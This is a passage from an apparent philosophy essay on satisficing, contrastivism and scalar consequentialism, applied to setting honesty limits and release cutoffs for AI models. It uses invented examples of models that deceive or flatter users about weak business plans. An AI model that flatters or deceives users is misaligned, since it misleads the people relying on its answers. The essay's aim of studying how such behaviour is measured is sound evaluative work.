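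The ceiling applies only to what people are obliged to do, so a person can do less than would be best without doing wrong. In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* (2019), Chappell keeps a maximizing account of what people have most reason to do and a scalar account of how weighty their reasons are.

Chappell thinks the most serious objection to his view is that it leaves too little room for private projects. Anyone who trains for a marathon could probably put the same willpower into something that does more good. He replies that giving up all such projects for life would be very hard, even if giving up one training session is easy. He doesn't consider this reply decisive.

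### Slater's cases

Slater makes the better act slightly harder, so that Chappell's formula permits the killing again. He starts from Joe Horton's example of a building about to fall on two children. You can do nothing, or you can save one child or both, losing both arms either way. Most people think you may do nothing, but that if you save anyone, you must save both. Chappell's formula gives this result because saving the second child takes no extra effort.

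Slater then supposes that the second child has a cold, which you would catch. Saving both is now slightly harder than saving one. If you may do nothing, X is too low to require either rescue. Since saving both takes more willpower than saving one, the formula no longer compares them, so you may leave the second child to die to avoid a cold. Under the same formula, you may murder Bob if doing nothing is permissible, killing him saves the passengers, and using the sandbag is a little more trouble than using the gun.

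One repair is to compare acts that take roughly the same effort. Slater imagines a case where giving anything from £50 to £99 feels about equally hard, but giving £100 feels like a bigger step. Giving £50 saves one child, £99 also buys that child some toys, and £100 saves two children. Under the repair, someone who considers giving £50 must give £99, but doesn't have to give the extra pound that would save the second child. If the donor must check again from £99, and from each new amount, the small steps can add up to the unlimited demands that satisficing was meant to prevent.

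Another repair forbids an act only if a similar effort would do "significantly more good", and Slater again faces Hurka's distinction. If "significantly" means a large share of the good at stake, one death among a thousand passengers may not count, so the rule may allow Bob's death. If it means a fixed amount, such as one life, a donor who has given generously must keep giving as long as a few more dollars would save someone else. Yet a person who stops at X can still keep the rest.

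Slater finds a ratio more promising. On this view, an act is forbidden if some alternative offers enough extra good relative to the extra effort it takes. But he imagines an agent who hates Bob so much that walking to the sandbag instead of the gun would take enormous willpower. The ratio is then low, so the agent is permitted to shoot. One could instead measure effort by what a typical person would find hard, but that abandons Chappell's reason for caring about effort, which was the strain on the person who has to act.

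### Extra good for extra burden

Konstantin Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, adopts the ratio but rejects the absolute limit on burdens. He accepts that Slater's cases are a problem for Chappell and attributes the problem to that limit, which he thinks is too high in some cases and too low in others.

A light burden can be too much to demand if the benefit is trivial. Weber imagines that he has a spare bouquet his elderly neighbour would enjoy a little, but the weather is bad and his chair is comfortable. Taking the flowers over would be kind and well within any reasonable limit on effort, yet he thinks nobody could blame him for staying in. A huge burden can also be obligatory. If Weber is stuck on a railway line and can save himself only by blowing up a full passenger train, he must let the train kill him.

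Weber therefore sets the threshold on a ratio. For an act a that is better and more burdensome than an act b, the ratio is

(goodness of a − goodness of b) ÷ (burden of a − burden of b).

For Weber, an act is permissible if no alternative does more good for the same burden or less, and no alternative with a greater burden has a high enough ratio of extra good to extra burden. Weber doesn't decide whether burdens are losses of welfare or demands on willpower.

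Invented figures illustrate how this applies to the two children. Suppose each child saved is worth 10, losing both arms is a burden of 100, the cold is a burden of 1, and the required ratio of gain to burden is 1. Going from doing nothing to saving both gains 20 for a burden of 101, a ratio of about 0.2, so you may do nothing. Going from saving one to saving both gains 10 for a burden of 1, a ratio of 10, so you may not save just one. The rule gives the verdicts most people wanted without setting a ceiling on effort. Safety engineers who require operators to reduce a risk "as far as is reasonably practicable" similarly judge whether a further reduction is worth the trouble.

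The rule has no upper limit, however. Suppose every €50 you donate saves a life and the first €50 is obligatory. With a constant ratio, each further €50 may be obligatory too, until you have nothing left. Ulla Wessels has proposed a "bulk discount", under which people who already carry heavy burdens are obliged to do more only if the ratio is higher. Weber thinks this is unnecessary because money matters more to people as they have less of it. The twenty-first payment therefore hurts more than the first, so the ratio falls while the threshold stays the same. This slows the growth of the demands but need not stop it, and Weber accepts that a person could be obliged to give up a great deal.

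Weber has a weaker answer to the case of the agent who hates Bob. He objects that Slater's version of the ratio rule still contains a ceiling on effort, but removing the ceiling doesn't help here. If burdens are demands on willpower, choosing the sandbag still does little extra good for much more strain, so the rule still permits the shooting. To forbid the shooting, the rule would have to exclude burdens that come from malice, which is close to what Chappell does when he raises the ceiling for people with bad motives.

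Weber also doesn't say how high the ratio should be. He thinks that would take careful study of many cases and a fuller account of burdens. Some object that a tiny difference can make an act wrong. He replies that the same is true of maximizing, where the second-best act is wrong however close it comes. But a maximizer can explain why the line falls where it does, since no available act is better than the best. Weber gives reasons for making the threshold a ratio, but he hasn't yet given a reason to set it at 10 rather than 9.

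## Contrastivism: claims that hold only relative to named alternatives

Weber, the satisficers and the maximizers disagree about which acts are permissible, but they all assume that an act is either permissible or not, given what else the agent could have done. Contrastivists reject this assumption. They think "you ought to do this" is incomplete until we know which alternatives the speaker is comparing the act with, much as "Leeds is to the north" is incomplete until we know what it is north of. They hold similar views about explanation, knowledge and reasons.

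### Why this rather than that

Warm air explains why it is raining rather than snowing, but not why it is raining rather than staying dry. If someone asks whether the warm air explains the rain but doesn't name an alternative, it is hard to know how to answer.

Traditional theories, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, treat explanation as a relation between two things. If p is the warm air and q is the rain, "p explains q" is

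E(p, q).

Contrastive theories add a place for a contrast class Q, the set of alternatives to which the claim is relative:

E(p, q, Q).

With Q = {rain, snow} the claim is true, and with Q = {rain, dry weather} it is false.

Bas van Fraassen, whose 1980 work on explanation prompted much of this literature, asked why Adam ate the apple. The question might be why he ate it rather than doing something else with it, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam ate it rather than Satan. In the version given in *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), hunger explains why Adam ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than the pear. Claims about causes depend on contrasts in a similar way. Philosophers had studied how stressing a particular word changes a causal claim in one literature, and how it changes an explanation in another that was almost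 entirely separate. Hitchcock's *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* offered a single account of both.

Contrasts also help explain why people who agree on the facts can give different explanations. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton considers a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, and a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Lipton thinks both can be right. The drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while the lack of reserves may explain why the famine happened in India rather than in another country.

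Lipton proposes that a good answer cites a cause that made the difference between the two cases. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones doesn't. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones became ill only if Jones didn't also have syphilis. Lipton admits this is too simple for some cases. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer to compare it with.

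Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that "rather than" covers two kinds of contrast. When we ask why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, the two acts belong in one contrast class because he couldn't have done both. Smith and Jones could both have become ill, so asking why Smith rather than Jones got paresis combines two questions: why Smith got it instead of staying free of it, and why Jones stayed free of it instead of getting it. Gijsbers calls this a "contrast of parallels" because the same generalisation about syphilis answers both.

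Some philosophers deny that explanation needs an extra place for the alternative. They think "why P rather than Q?" just combines "why P?" and "why not Q?". In Lipton's counterexample, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to the theatre at all. Gijsbers adds that the contrastive question, unlike "why P?", lets the person answering take for granted that Lipton went to one of the two plays. In a later article, though, Gijsbers accepts that a non-contrastivist can resist the standard examples, and thinks the two positions can be reconciled.

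### Knowledge, obligation and reasons

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer treats knowledge the same way. He replaces K(s, p), "s knows that p", with K(s, p, Q), "s knows that p out of Q". Someone with a little experience of birds may know that the bird on the fence is a canary rather than a raven, but not that it is a canary rather than a goldfinch. Schaffer thinks we talk about knowledge mainly to pick out good sources of information, and a person can be a good source on only one of these questions.

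Contrastivists also use this idea to answer an old sceptical puzzle. You know you have hands. If you have hands, you are not a brain in a vat that only seems to have them. Yet you don't seem to know you are not a brain in a vat. On the contrastive view, you know you have hands rather than flippers, but you don't know you have hands rather than being a brain in a vat. The puzzle arises from treating these as one piece of knowledge.

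For obligation, the simplest version comes from Frank Jackson. Let O(A, Q) mean that you ought to do A out of the set Q. Then

O(A, Q) is true exactly when A is the best alternative in Q.

Suppose you can get to work by bike, by bus or in your SUV, and all that matters is exercise and the environment. The bike is best and the SUV is worst. *Deontic Reasoning Across Contexts* (Snedegar, 2014) uses this case to show that it can be true that you ought to take the bus out of {bus, SUV} but not true that you ought to take the bus out of {bus, bike}.

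Contrastivists claim that the verdict on what you ought to do can change with the alternatives named, even while the available options stay the same. This goes further than the view, which almost everyone accepts, that what you ought to do depends on what you can do. If a thief takes your bike, for example, you ought to take the bus. The comparative formulas for "good enough" also depend on the available options, but their verdict is fixed once those options are settled. For a contrastivist, even when your bike is in the hall and cycling would be best, you ought to take the bus rather than drive.

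A non-contrastivist can read that last sentence as the conditional "if you are going to take either the bus or the SUV, you ought to take the bus". Schaffer, writing about the parallel case of knowledge, objects that "rather than" doesn't normally introduce an "if". "She bought a canary rather than a raven" contains no hidden condition. That is a fair point about English, but someone who uses the conditional will still give the commuter the same advice.

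Jackson's argument uses an imaginary conversation about Lucretia, a poisoner. One speaker thinks she ought to have used less painful poisons, another that she ought to have used painless ones, a third that she ought to have used politics instead, and a fourth that she ought never to have existed. Each remark seems right when somebody makes it. But under a standard rule, if something ought to be so, whatever it entails ought to be so too. Lucretia couldn't have used painless poisons without existing, so the second remark implies that she ought to have existed, which contradicts the fourth. Jackson proposes that each speaker compares Lucretia's conduct with a different set of alternatives.

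Reasons also seem to hold only relative to alternatives. Snedegar's *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion* (2013) gives the example of a friend's birthday, which is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake. A review of Snedegar's book *Contrastive Reasons* uses the example of a headache, which is a reason to spend the evening reading rather than clubbing, but not rather than knitting. On Snedegar's view, it is a mistake to ask whether the headache is a reason to read without naming an alternative.

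Snedegar also has an argument that depends less on how people talk. Many philosophers think that a fact is a reason for an act if it explains why the act would promote some valuable goal. Suppose the goal is to relieve hunger, and a charity gets donations to the right place only 20% of the time. Giving to that charity promotes the goal compared with spending the money on an expensive dinner, but not compared with giving to a reliable charity. If promotion isn't relative to an alternative, only one of these verdicts can be right. The obvious alternative is that there is some reason to give to the unreliable charity and a stronger reason to give to the reliable one. He replies that "rather than" doesn't normally mean "stronger than", but this reply again depends on how people talk.

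### Honest compared with what?

Contrastivists have applied their theory to obligation, reasons, freedom, responsibility and luck. No contrastive account of virtue or character appears to have been published, so applying the theory to honesty goes beyond what its defenders have argued.

Curzer (2023), who writes on virtue ethics, comes close to contrastivism in one respect. He argues that we don't need an ideal to evaluate or rank character traits. We can hold that virtue is better than continence (doing the right thing in spite of temptation) and that continence is better than vice. But a person can rank traits this way without thinking that "honest" is incomplete until someone names an alternative.

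A closer model is Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's account of addiction, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Al, an alcoholic, drinks whisky at eight o'clock. He may have been free to drink whisky rather than wine, and to drink at eight rather than at nine, but not to drink whisky rather than something without alcohol. Whether Al has control over his drinking therefore depends on the alternative. Honesty could be similar, and Gijsbers's distinction suggests two ways it might be.

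One option is to compare the agent with another agent. In the invented example of the four standards, the new model, at 12%, would be honest relative to its predecessor, at 20%, but not relative to the best rival, at 9%. This is a contrast of parallels, because both models in a pair could have done well, and supporting the claim requires measuring both.

Everyone agrees that the new model is more honest than its predecessor, but the contrastivist holds that the plain statement "the model is honest" is incomplete until it names an alternative. Siscoe would call that statement false, and Swanton would judge it by a threshold suited to the circumstances. Siscoe's evidence about English counts against the contrastivist. If "honest" were relative to another agent, asking for "the honest person" should pick out the one who lies less in any pair of liars who lie to different degrees. It seems to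 do so, if at all, only when one is far worse than the other.

The other way is to compare what the agent does with something else it might have done. Suppose users show a model their weak business plans, and the model can say that a plan is weak, praise it, or avoid giving an opinion. In 100 such conversations, again with invented figures, it tells the truth 30 times, flatters the user 5 times and avoids the question 65 times. The model is truthful rather than flattering, since 30 of the 35 opinions it gave (86%) were true, but it is not truthful rather than silent, since it avoided the question more often than it told the truth.

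A developer could report the 86% and a critic could report that the model told users the truth only 30% of the time. Both would be correct, but they would be using different contrast classes, and a reader who saw only the word "honest" could not tell which. Whether silence should count against the model depends on the model's job, as it did for the would-be spy who left out a previous marriage.

### The appropriate alternative

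People make most everyday moral claims, such as "that was a good thing to do", without naming an alternative. For such claims to be true or false, something else has to supply the contrast class.

Alastair Norcross, a consequentialist, thinks the conversation does. His main example is a burning building with ten people inside. An agent brings them out one at a time, at considerable risk, and stops after nine, exhausted and burned. It seems harsh to deny that her rescue of nine people was good, but it also seems wrong to call it good without qualification when she could have saved the tenth.

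Norcross compares the act with what he calls "the appropriate alternative", which varies from one conversation to another. Let v(A) be the value of an act's consequences and let v(c) be the value of the alternative that is appropriate in conversation c. Then someone who calls A good speaks truly exactly when

v(A) > v(c),

and someone who calls A right speaks truly exactly when

v(A) ≥ v(c).

For Norcross, an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than the appropriate alternative would have. Similarly, the claim that rescuing nine of ten people is good is true if the appropriate alternative is rescuing nobody, but false if it is rescuing all ten. In the terms used for AI models, this is a comparative threshold with a baseline set by the conversation.

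In *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) objects that Norcross never explains what makes an alternative appropriate. Norcross thinks that in most conversations the appropriate alternative in the burning building is rescuing nobody, or perhaps one person, so even rescuing three would be good. Sinnott-Armstrong suspects that many people would instead compare rescuing three with rescuing four, and so deny that it was good. He considers several ways to decide which alternative is appropriate and finds a problem with each, though he allows that Norcross might have another.

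Moral norms can't settle which alternatives are relevant, because the account would then be circular. It would explain what is good by referring to the alternatives that it is good to consider. What people normally do can't settle it either. If few firefighters would rescue all ten, but only because most of them are lazy or selfish, that doesn't excuse the agent. An institution's rules also can't settle it when the institution is a violent gang.

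An alternative doesn't become appropriate just because people in the conversation pay attention to it. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a defence lawyer who tells the court that his client did a good deed by killing only three people when he could have killed five. The judge and jury have to consider what the lawyer says, but that doesn't make killing five the right comparison. Changing how an act is described doesn't make an alternative appropriate either. A rich man's act might be described as giving $1,000 to homeless people in Dallas, or as switching that money from famine victims in Somalia. The first description suggests a comparison with giving nothing and the second with giving to Somalia, but he can't make his act good by choosing the first.

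It is also unclear whose context matters. A speaker may call an act good because she can't think of anything better, even though the agent had thought of something better and rejected it out of selfishness. A blog post has many readers, with different ideas of what to compare. Attention, norms and descriptions could all play some part, but then we would need a way to weigh them when they conflict.

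Sinnott-Armstrong's solution is to make only claims that name their alternatives. For example, it was good to save nine people rather than eight, but bad to save nine rather than ten. "The rescue of nine was good" means that it was good in contrast with the relevant alternatives. He suspends belief about whether any alternatives are relevant, without claiming that none are, so he neither asserts nor denies that the rescue was good.

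Norcross's reply, *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), ties the standard to what people can reasonably expect. Someone who calls the rescue good probably assumes that saving nine, at that level of risk, is as much as anyone could expect. Someone who disagrees may have expected all ten to be saved. Norcross compares them to two people arguing over whether the basketball player Steve Nash, at six feet three inches, is tall. He is tall for a Canadian man but not for a professional player, and the argument ends when each person explains what they meant. The two people judging the rescue might still disagree about what to expect. Norcross answers that what the speaker meant can be true while what the hearer understood is false.

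He also replies to another critic that real uncertainty is rare. For example, nobody needs the details of a conversation to know that poking a man in the eye with a sharp stick harmed him. He struggles to see how his view differs from Sinnott-Armstrong's.

This seems reasonable as an account of conversation, since people manage despite misunderstanding one another over many words. It helps less when the parties have to reach one decision. Suppose a developer thinks that 12% is as good as anyone can expect, and a regulator expects 5%. They could both be right when the developer calls the model acceptable and the regulator calls it unacceptable, but they would still have to settle which expectation was reasonable to decide whether the model goes on sale.

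Other contrastivists draw on linguistics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a popular answer is that the question under discussion supplies the contrast class. If we are asking whether a bird is a canary or a raven, those are the alternatives. Linguists already use such questions to explain other things, such as the effect of stressing a word, which gives contrastivists some independent reason to think that conversations have a contrast class. But the lawyer is trying to change the question under discussion, and if he succeeds, contrastivists still need a reason to reject his comparison.

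### Burning down the neighbour's house

If only the comparison matters, a bad enough alternative seems to justify anything. For example, it would be true that you ought to burn down your neighbour's house while she is at work rather than with her inside. You could also leave the house alone, but that option is not in the contrast class.

The contrastivist can accept the long sentence. It isn't obviously false, since burning down an empty house is clearly better than burning down an occupied one. The short sentence, "you ought to burn down her house while she is at work", sounds absurd. In any ordinary conversation, the alternatives include leaving the house alone, so the short sentence is false.

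This works only if something other than the speaker's wishes fixes the contrast class. Otherwise an arsonist could make the short sentence true by thinking only of worse crimes. The thoughts of the person acting can't fix it either, as an objection from Andrew Jordan shows. A virtuous person whose pet is sick takes it to the vet without considering the cost or anything else. If the contrast class were whatever she had in mind, it would contain no alternatives to compare.

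### What you really ought to do

Contrastivism might frustrate someone who knows that they ought to take the bus rather than drive, but still wants to know whether they ought to take the bus. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a donor who asks whether to give $1,000. The contrastivist tells him that he should give $1,000 rather than $100 and should not give $1,000 rather than $10,000. Sinnott-Armstrong admits that the donor will probably be disappointed, but he defends these answers on the grounds that they are easier to agree on than a plain yes or no and show how much praise or blame the donor would deserve.

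A contrastivist who wants to say more can single out one contrast class as special, most naturally the set of everything the person could do. Relative to that set, the commuter ought to cycle, and we can call cycling what she really ought to do.

But the special class brings back views that contrastivism seemed to avoid. If you ought to do the best act in the set, and the set contains every available act, you have to maximize, so the donor has to give as long as giving does more good than anything else he could do. Similarly, if the contrast class for honesty contains every possible agent, including one that never deceives anybody, only a perfectly honest agent ranks highest. This is Siscoe's standard. To get a more lenient one, the contrastivist has to leave out some alternatives and explain why those should be excluded.

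### Moving from one comparison to another

Contrastivists block some inferences on purpose. If you ought to post a letter, the standard rule implies that you ought to post it or burn it, because posting it is one way of doing that. You could then meet this supposed obligation by burning the letter. Contrastivists point out that "post it" and "post it or burn it" overlap, so they can't both belong to one set of exclusive alternatives, and the inference relies on an unstated change of set.

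But many inferences of this kind are good. If you ought to cycle rather than take the bus, and take the bus rather than drive, you ought to cycle rather than drive. Snedegar shows that Jackson's theory can keep such inferences, because it ranks all the acts once and the ranking doesn't change with the contrast class. If A is the best act in a set, it is still the best when we remove some of the others. If A is the best in each of two sets, it is also the best in the two combined, provided that all the alternatives are mutually exclusive. And if A ranks above B and B above C, A ranks above C.

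In the theory, what you ought to do depends on which alternatives are being compared, but the ranking of acts by how good they are stays fixed. Models can be ranked in a similar way. If their deception rates come from the same test, a model with a rate of 12% does better than one at 15% and also better than one at 20%.

Claims about what a single model tends to do are less secure, because a model's behaviour may not follow a fixed ranking. In the conversations about business plans, the model told the truth 30 times and flattered 5 times when it could also avoid the question. Suppose it would have flattered in every case where it avoided the question. If a tester made it give an opinion every time, it would still tell the truth 30 times but would flatter 70 times, so flattery would now be more common than truth. A tester therefore can't assume that a result from one set of options will hold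 with another, even a smaller one.

### Naming the alternative in writing

People who write a standard can avoid much of this trouble by naming the alternative. For example, a regulator might require a new model to deceive on no more test items than the version on sale on 1 January, with both models allowed to decline to answer. Norcross and Sinnott-Armstrong would agree about what that rule means. Nobody would have to work out which alternative the regulator had in mind, or whether a developer and a customer had understood the rule differently.

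Naming the January version in the claim doesn't show that it was a good choice of comparison. If it deceived on 40% of the items, a new model that deceives on 12% passes easily. The claim that the new model is honest compared with the January version would be clear and true, but no more reassuring than the lawyer's point that his client could have killed five people. The regulator would need a further reason to defend the comparison, for example that people would keep using the January version if the new model weren't released. Showing that other developers' models deceive about as often wouldn't be enough, since they could all be doing badly, like the firefighters who stop too early.

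## The scalar view and the charge that every cutoff is arbitrary

Norcross says that which acts count as right depends on the conversation, because he thinks morality itself contains no line between right and wrong. On this scalar view, acts are only better or worse than their alternatives, by a little or a lot. Once we have ranked the options and measured the gaps between them, there is nothing more to find out about which are right.

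Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, addresses the argument to people who already judge acts by their results. His example is a doctor who could go to help with an epidemic in a remote village, at great risk to himself. A maximizer has to say that the doctor must go, while a satisficer can say that he may stay. Norcross says only that going would be best, and denies that there is a further fact about whether the doctor must go.

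### From 9% to 10%

Suppose people with a certain income ought to give 10% of it to charity. Smith is deciding between 9% and 10%, and Jones, who earns the same, is deciding between 11% and 12%. Either increase would raise $5,000 and do the same amount of good. If there is an important moral line at 10%, Smith's choice should matter more than Jones's. But Norcross thinks a utilitarian would try equally hard to persuade either of them to give the higher amount.

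He then makes the choices slightly unequal. The line is now at $10,000. Smith is wavering between giving $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. If crossing the line mattered in itself, it should outweigh at least a dollar, and persuading Smith should take priority. Norcross thinks no utilitarian would give Smith priority, since persuading Jones raises a dollar more.

Norcross also argues that any point on the scale would be an arbitrary place for the line, including the maximizers' choice of the best option, even though that is a definite point. He thinks the line between the best act and the second best is a convention, like the lines used to award prizes in a race. People care a great deal about the gap between first and second place, however small, but they also give medals to the top three and could have honoured those three equally.

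He does accept one line that isn't a convention. Each being's experience gets a positive number if it is better than no experience and a negative number if it is worse. A state of affairs is good if the sum of these numbers is above zero and bad if it is below.

Even the line at zero has no special importance, as Norcross shows with an example. Two gods, Bart and Lisa, are each about to toss a coin to decide which world to create. Bart's possible worlds are worth −1 and +1, and Lisa's are worth +1 and +1 billion. If you have time to talk to only one of them, you should obviously talk to Lisa, although only Bart's possible worlds fall on opposite sides of zero. A line can therefore have a principled position without making small differences near it important.

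The same reasoning applies to a limit on deception. If each percentage point does equal harm, reducing a model's deception rate from 11% to 10% is worth as much as reducing it from 10% to 9%. But a 10% limit gives the developer a strong incentive to make the first improvement and none to make the second.

### What the line is for

In *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism*, Lawlor (2009) sees nothing odd in deriving an all-or-nothing property from a matter of degree. He gives an example, quoted in McElwee's *Right and Wrong* (2022), from the long jump. The length of a jump is a matter of degree, but a jumper either wins the competition or doesn't. The example shows that such properties exist, though Norcross could answer that somebody had to make the rule that the longest jump wins.

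Lawlor also denies that Norcross can show that every threshold is arbitrary. He thinks the cases about Smith and Jones show only that consequentialists don't care whether an act is permissible. His only praise for the scalar view is that it is the most honest form of consequentialism, because its supporters don't pretend to care.

Gerald Lang replies, as McElwee reports, that the argument from persuasion would also count against the scalar view. Suppose you can persuade either Smith to raise his giving from 9% to 10% or Jones to raise his from 10% to 11%. Persuading Jones would make his act better than Smith's, while persuading Smith would make their acts equally good. A utilitarian doesn't mind which you do, because the charity gets the same amount either way. By Norcross's reasoning, facts about whose act is better would also be unimportant, yet he wants to keep those facts. This is a good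 reply to the argument from persuasion, but it doesn't tell us where to put a threshold.

In *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, Chappell thinks the charge of arbitrariness arises from a deeper problem, that consequentialists rarely explain what the line is meant to signify. If it signifies blame, as in his own theory of effort, crossing it can affect what Smith deserves without giving anyone a reason to persuade Smith first. The line could instead mark the point where the moral reasons for a sacrifice balance the agent's personal reasons against it, with the personal reasons given extra weight. Morality requires the sacrifice when the moral reasons outweigh the personal ones. To find this line, we need to know how much extra weight people may give to their own interests.

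McElwee also ties wrongness to blame, and uses this connection to explain why people say that one act is more wrong than another, but not that one is more right than another. Blame can be mild or severe, but not deserving blame has no degrees. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, instead holds that rightness and wrongness both vary continuously. McElwee points out that a satisficer can agree with most of the scalar view, including the ranking of acts and the size of the gaps between them. The two views differ only over whether to keep the categories of required, permitted and forbidden.

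Chappell's account leaves a wide range between the best act and the least that decency requires. Within that range, he says, doing more good is better, but no authoritative standard sets how high we should aim. A developer choosing between limits of 9% and 10%, both of them decent, could conclude that the limit that does more good is better, but not that it has to choose it. Lawlor (2009), in *Alternatives to the Threshold Account*, describes a further worry that consequentialists who allow less than the best, but can't justify a particular cutoff, may end up with a theory that demands nothing.

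### Whether the scalar view asks less of anyone

Case (2016) argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that a moral theory with no requirements can still be demanding. He imagines a burdensome law that everybody agrees is useless and nobody enforces. The law formally makes demands, but few people would worry about them. Case concludes that a moral theory is demanding if it gives us most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things, whether or not it calls them requirements.

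On that measure, the scalar view can be as demanding as maximizing. Critics ask whether Norcross can condemn murder strongly enough if he can't call it wrong. He answers that the badness of an outcome gives us as much reason to avoid it as wrongness would. Case applies the same answer to charity. If maximizers are right that we have decisive reason to give all our disposable income to famine relief, dropping the word "required" doesn't weaken that reason. A scalar theorist could reply that moral reasons don't always outweigh personal ones, but a maximizer could give the same reply.

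A developer may even have to do more under the scalar view than under a threshold. Suppose a developer could reduce a model's deception rate from 8% to 4% with little effort. Under a 10% limit, it doesn't need to. Under the scalar view, it has as much reason to do so as it had to reduce the rate from 12% to 8%, provided that each lie does equal harm.

### Pass marks in examinations

Education researchers had the same argument about examinations. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text on educational measurement, says that much of the early work on pass marks assumed there was a correct mark to find, just as a population has an average height. In 1978 the researcher Gene Glass argued that there was no correct mark, and called attempts to set standards "either blatantly arbitrary" or the product of arbitrary premises.

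The Angoff method, which takes its name from the psychologist William Angoff, shows what he meant. Experts picture a candidate who is only just competent. For each question, each expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. Adding up one expert's estimates gives the score that the expert would expect from the candidate, and the average across the panel is the pass mark. With J experts, where e(i, j) is expert j's estimate for question i,

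pass mark = (1/J) × the sum of e(i, j) over all questions and experts.

Suppose a test has four questions. One expert's estimates are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 2.6. Another's are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 2.2. The pass mark is the average of the two totals, 2.4 out of 4, or 60%.

The calculation is exact, but it starts from the experts' idea of a barely competent candidate, and a panel with a stronger candidate in mind would set a higher pass mark. The pass mark also depends on the method. Andrew and Hecht found in 1976 that Nedelsky's method gave a lower pass mark than Ebel's on a national examination for health professionals.

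Glass thought that arbitrary decisions were sometimes unavoidable but risky, because their consequences were hard to predict, and he preferred ways of using test results that involved fewer of them. One can tell whether pupils are doing better or worse than last year without first deciding how well they ought to do. This is close to the scalar view, since it compares results without setting a cutoff.

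However, a comparison may not serve the purpose of an examination. *Setting Standards* discusses pass marks that let a fixed number of candidates through. Whether a candidate passes then depends partly on who else takes the test. The method selects the most able candidates but doesn't guarantee that any of them has a particular level of skill. Comparing results with last year's has a similar weakness. A class of student pilots that improves from disastrous to poor has made progress but still shouldn't be allowed to fly passengers.

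W. James Popham replied to Glass that "arbitrary" can mean either dependent on somebody's judgement or capricious. He accepted that pass marks are arbitrary in the first sense but denied that they have to be in the second, since experts who know the subject can set them by considering each question carefully.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that standards are mere whim. It doesn't fully solve the threshold problem, because a careful panel may have good reasons to set the mark between 55% and 65% but none to choose 60% over 61%.

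Popham and others also replied that a flawed standard could be better than none. That may depend on the purpose of the test, and *Standard setting issues and methods* considers the question separately for diagnosing pupils' difficulties, certifying candidates and evaluating programmes. A teacher who wants to know what a pupil should practise can look at the answers and needs no pass mark. A licensing board has to decide whether each candidate may practise medicine, so it will apply some cutoff even if it never writes one down.

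### Deriving a cutoff from the decision

Like the licensing board, a developer with a finished model must make a yes-or-no decision about whether to release it. Norcross can accept this. He allows that people may do well to use all-or-nothing rules in everyday decisions, and says we can judge competing rules by their results. He also thinks that knowing which option is better is enough to guide action. With only two options, the better one switches from releasing to withholding at some level of risk, and that level is a cutoff.

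Let B be the benefit of releasing the model compared with not releasing it, let H be the size of a possible disaster in the same units, and let p be the probability that releasing the model causes it. Count the result of not releasing as 0. The expected result of releasing is then B − p × H, so releasing is better exactly when

p < B/H.

With B = 1 and H = 10,000, the cutoff is 1 in 10,000.

The cutoff of 1 in 10,000 has the justification that the 10% limit lacked, because the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm only below that number. A developer that moved the cutoff to 2 in 10,000 would sometimes release models that it expected to do more harm than good.

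The derivation is also consistent with Norcross's point about small differences. At a risk of 1.01 in 10,000, the expected result of releasing the model is −0.01, so a developer that wrongly releases it loses very little. At a risk of 100 in 10,000, the expected result is −99. Releasing is wrong in both cases, but the second mistake is 9,900 times as bad. Like Norcross's line between good and bad worlds, the cutoff has a reason for its position, even though crossing it slightly makes little difference.

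One can set a limit on deception the same way. Suppose that each answer from a recipe model gives the user 1 unit of benefit compared with having no answer, and that a deceptive answer does 1,000 units of harm. If r is the rate of deception, the expected net benefit per answer is 1 − 1,000 × r, so the model does more good than harm if r is below 1 in 1,000. If a deceptive answer about drug doses does 100,000 units of harm, the limit for a medical model whose answers have the same benefit is 1 in 100,000. Siscoe's principle about imprecision and purpose couldn't supply either number. These limits are only as accurate as the estimates of benefit and harm. If the harm from a deceptive recipe might be anywhere from 500 to 2,000 units, the limit might be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. We would then be uncertain where the right cutoff is, but we would still have reasons for putting it in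 one place rather than another.

Even the simplest version of the formula depends on the alternative, because B is the benefit compared with not releasing. B may be 1 if customers would otherwise have nothing, but only 0.2 if they already have a model that is nearly as useful. In the second case, the cutoff falls to 1 in 50,000 even though the new model is the same.

The alternative matters more if it is dangerous too. Suppose a rival would cause the same disaster with probability q if the developer held back, and that releasing the model removes a share s of that risk, for instance by drawing customers away. (Whether a release really does this is a separate question.) Not releasing now has an expected result of −q × H. Releasing has an expected result of

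B − p × H − (1 − s) × q × H.

Releasing is better exactly when the second amount is larger than the first. Cancelling q × H from both sides and dividing by H gives

p < B/H + s × q.

If q is 5 in 10,000, the cutoff depends on s as follows, with each risk given as a number of chances in 10,000:

| Share of the rival's risk removed (s) | Cutoff for the new model's risk | Rival's remaining risk | Total at the cutoff |
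|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If the release removes all of the rival's risk, the developer can accept six times as much risk from its own model as it could with no rival, but if the release removes none of that risk, the rival makes no difference to the cutoff, however dangerous it is. The developer therefore has to show that its release would make the rival's recklessness less likely to end in disaster, not just that the rival is reckless.

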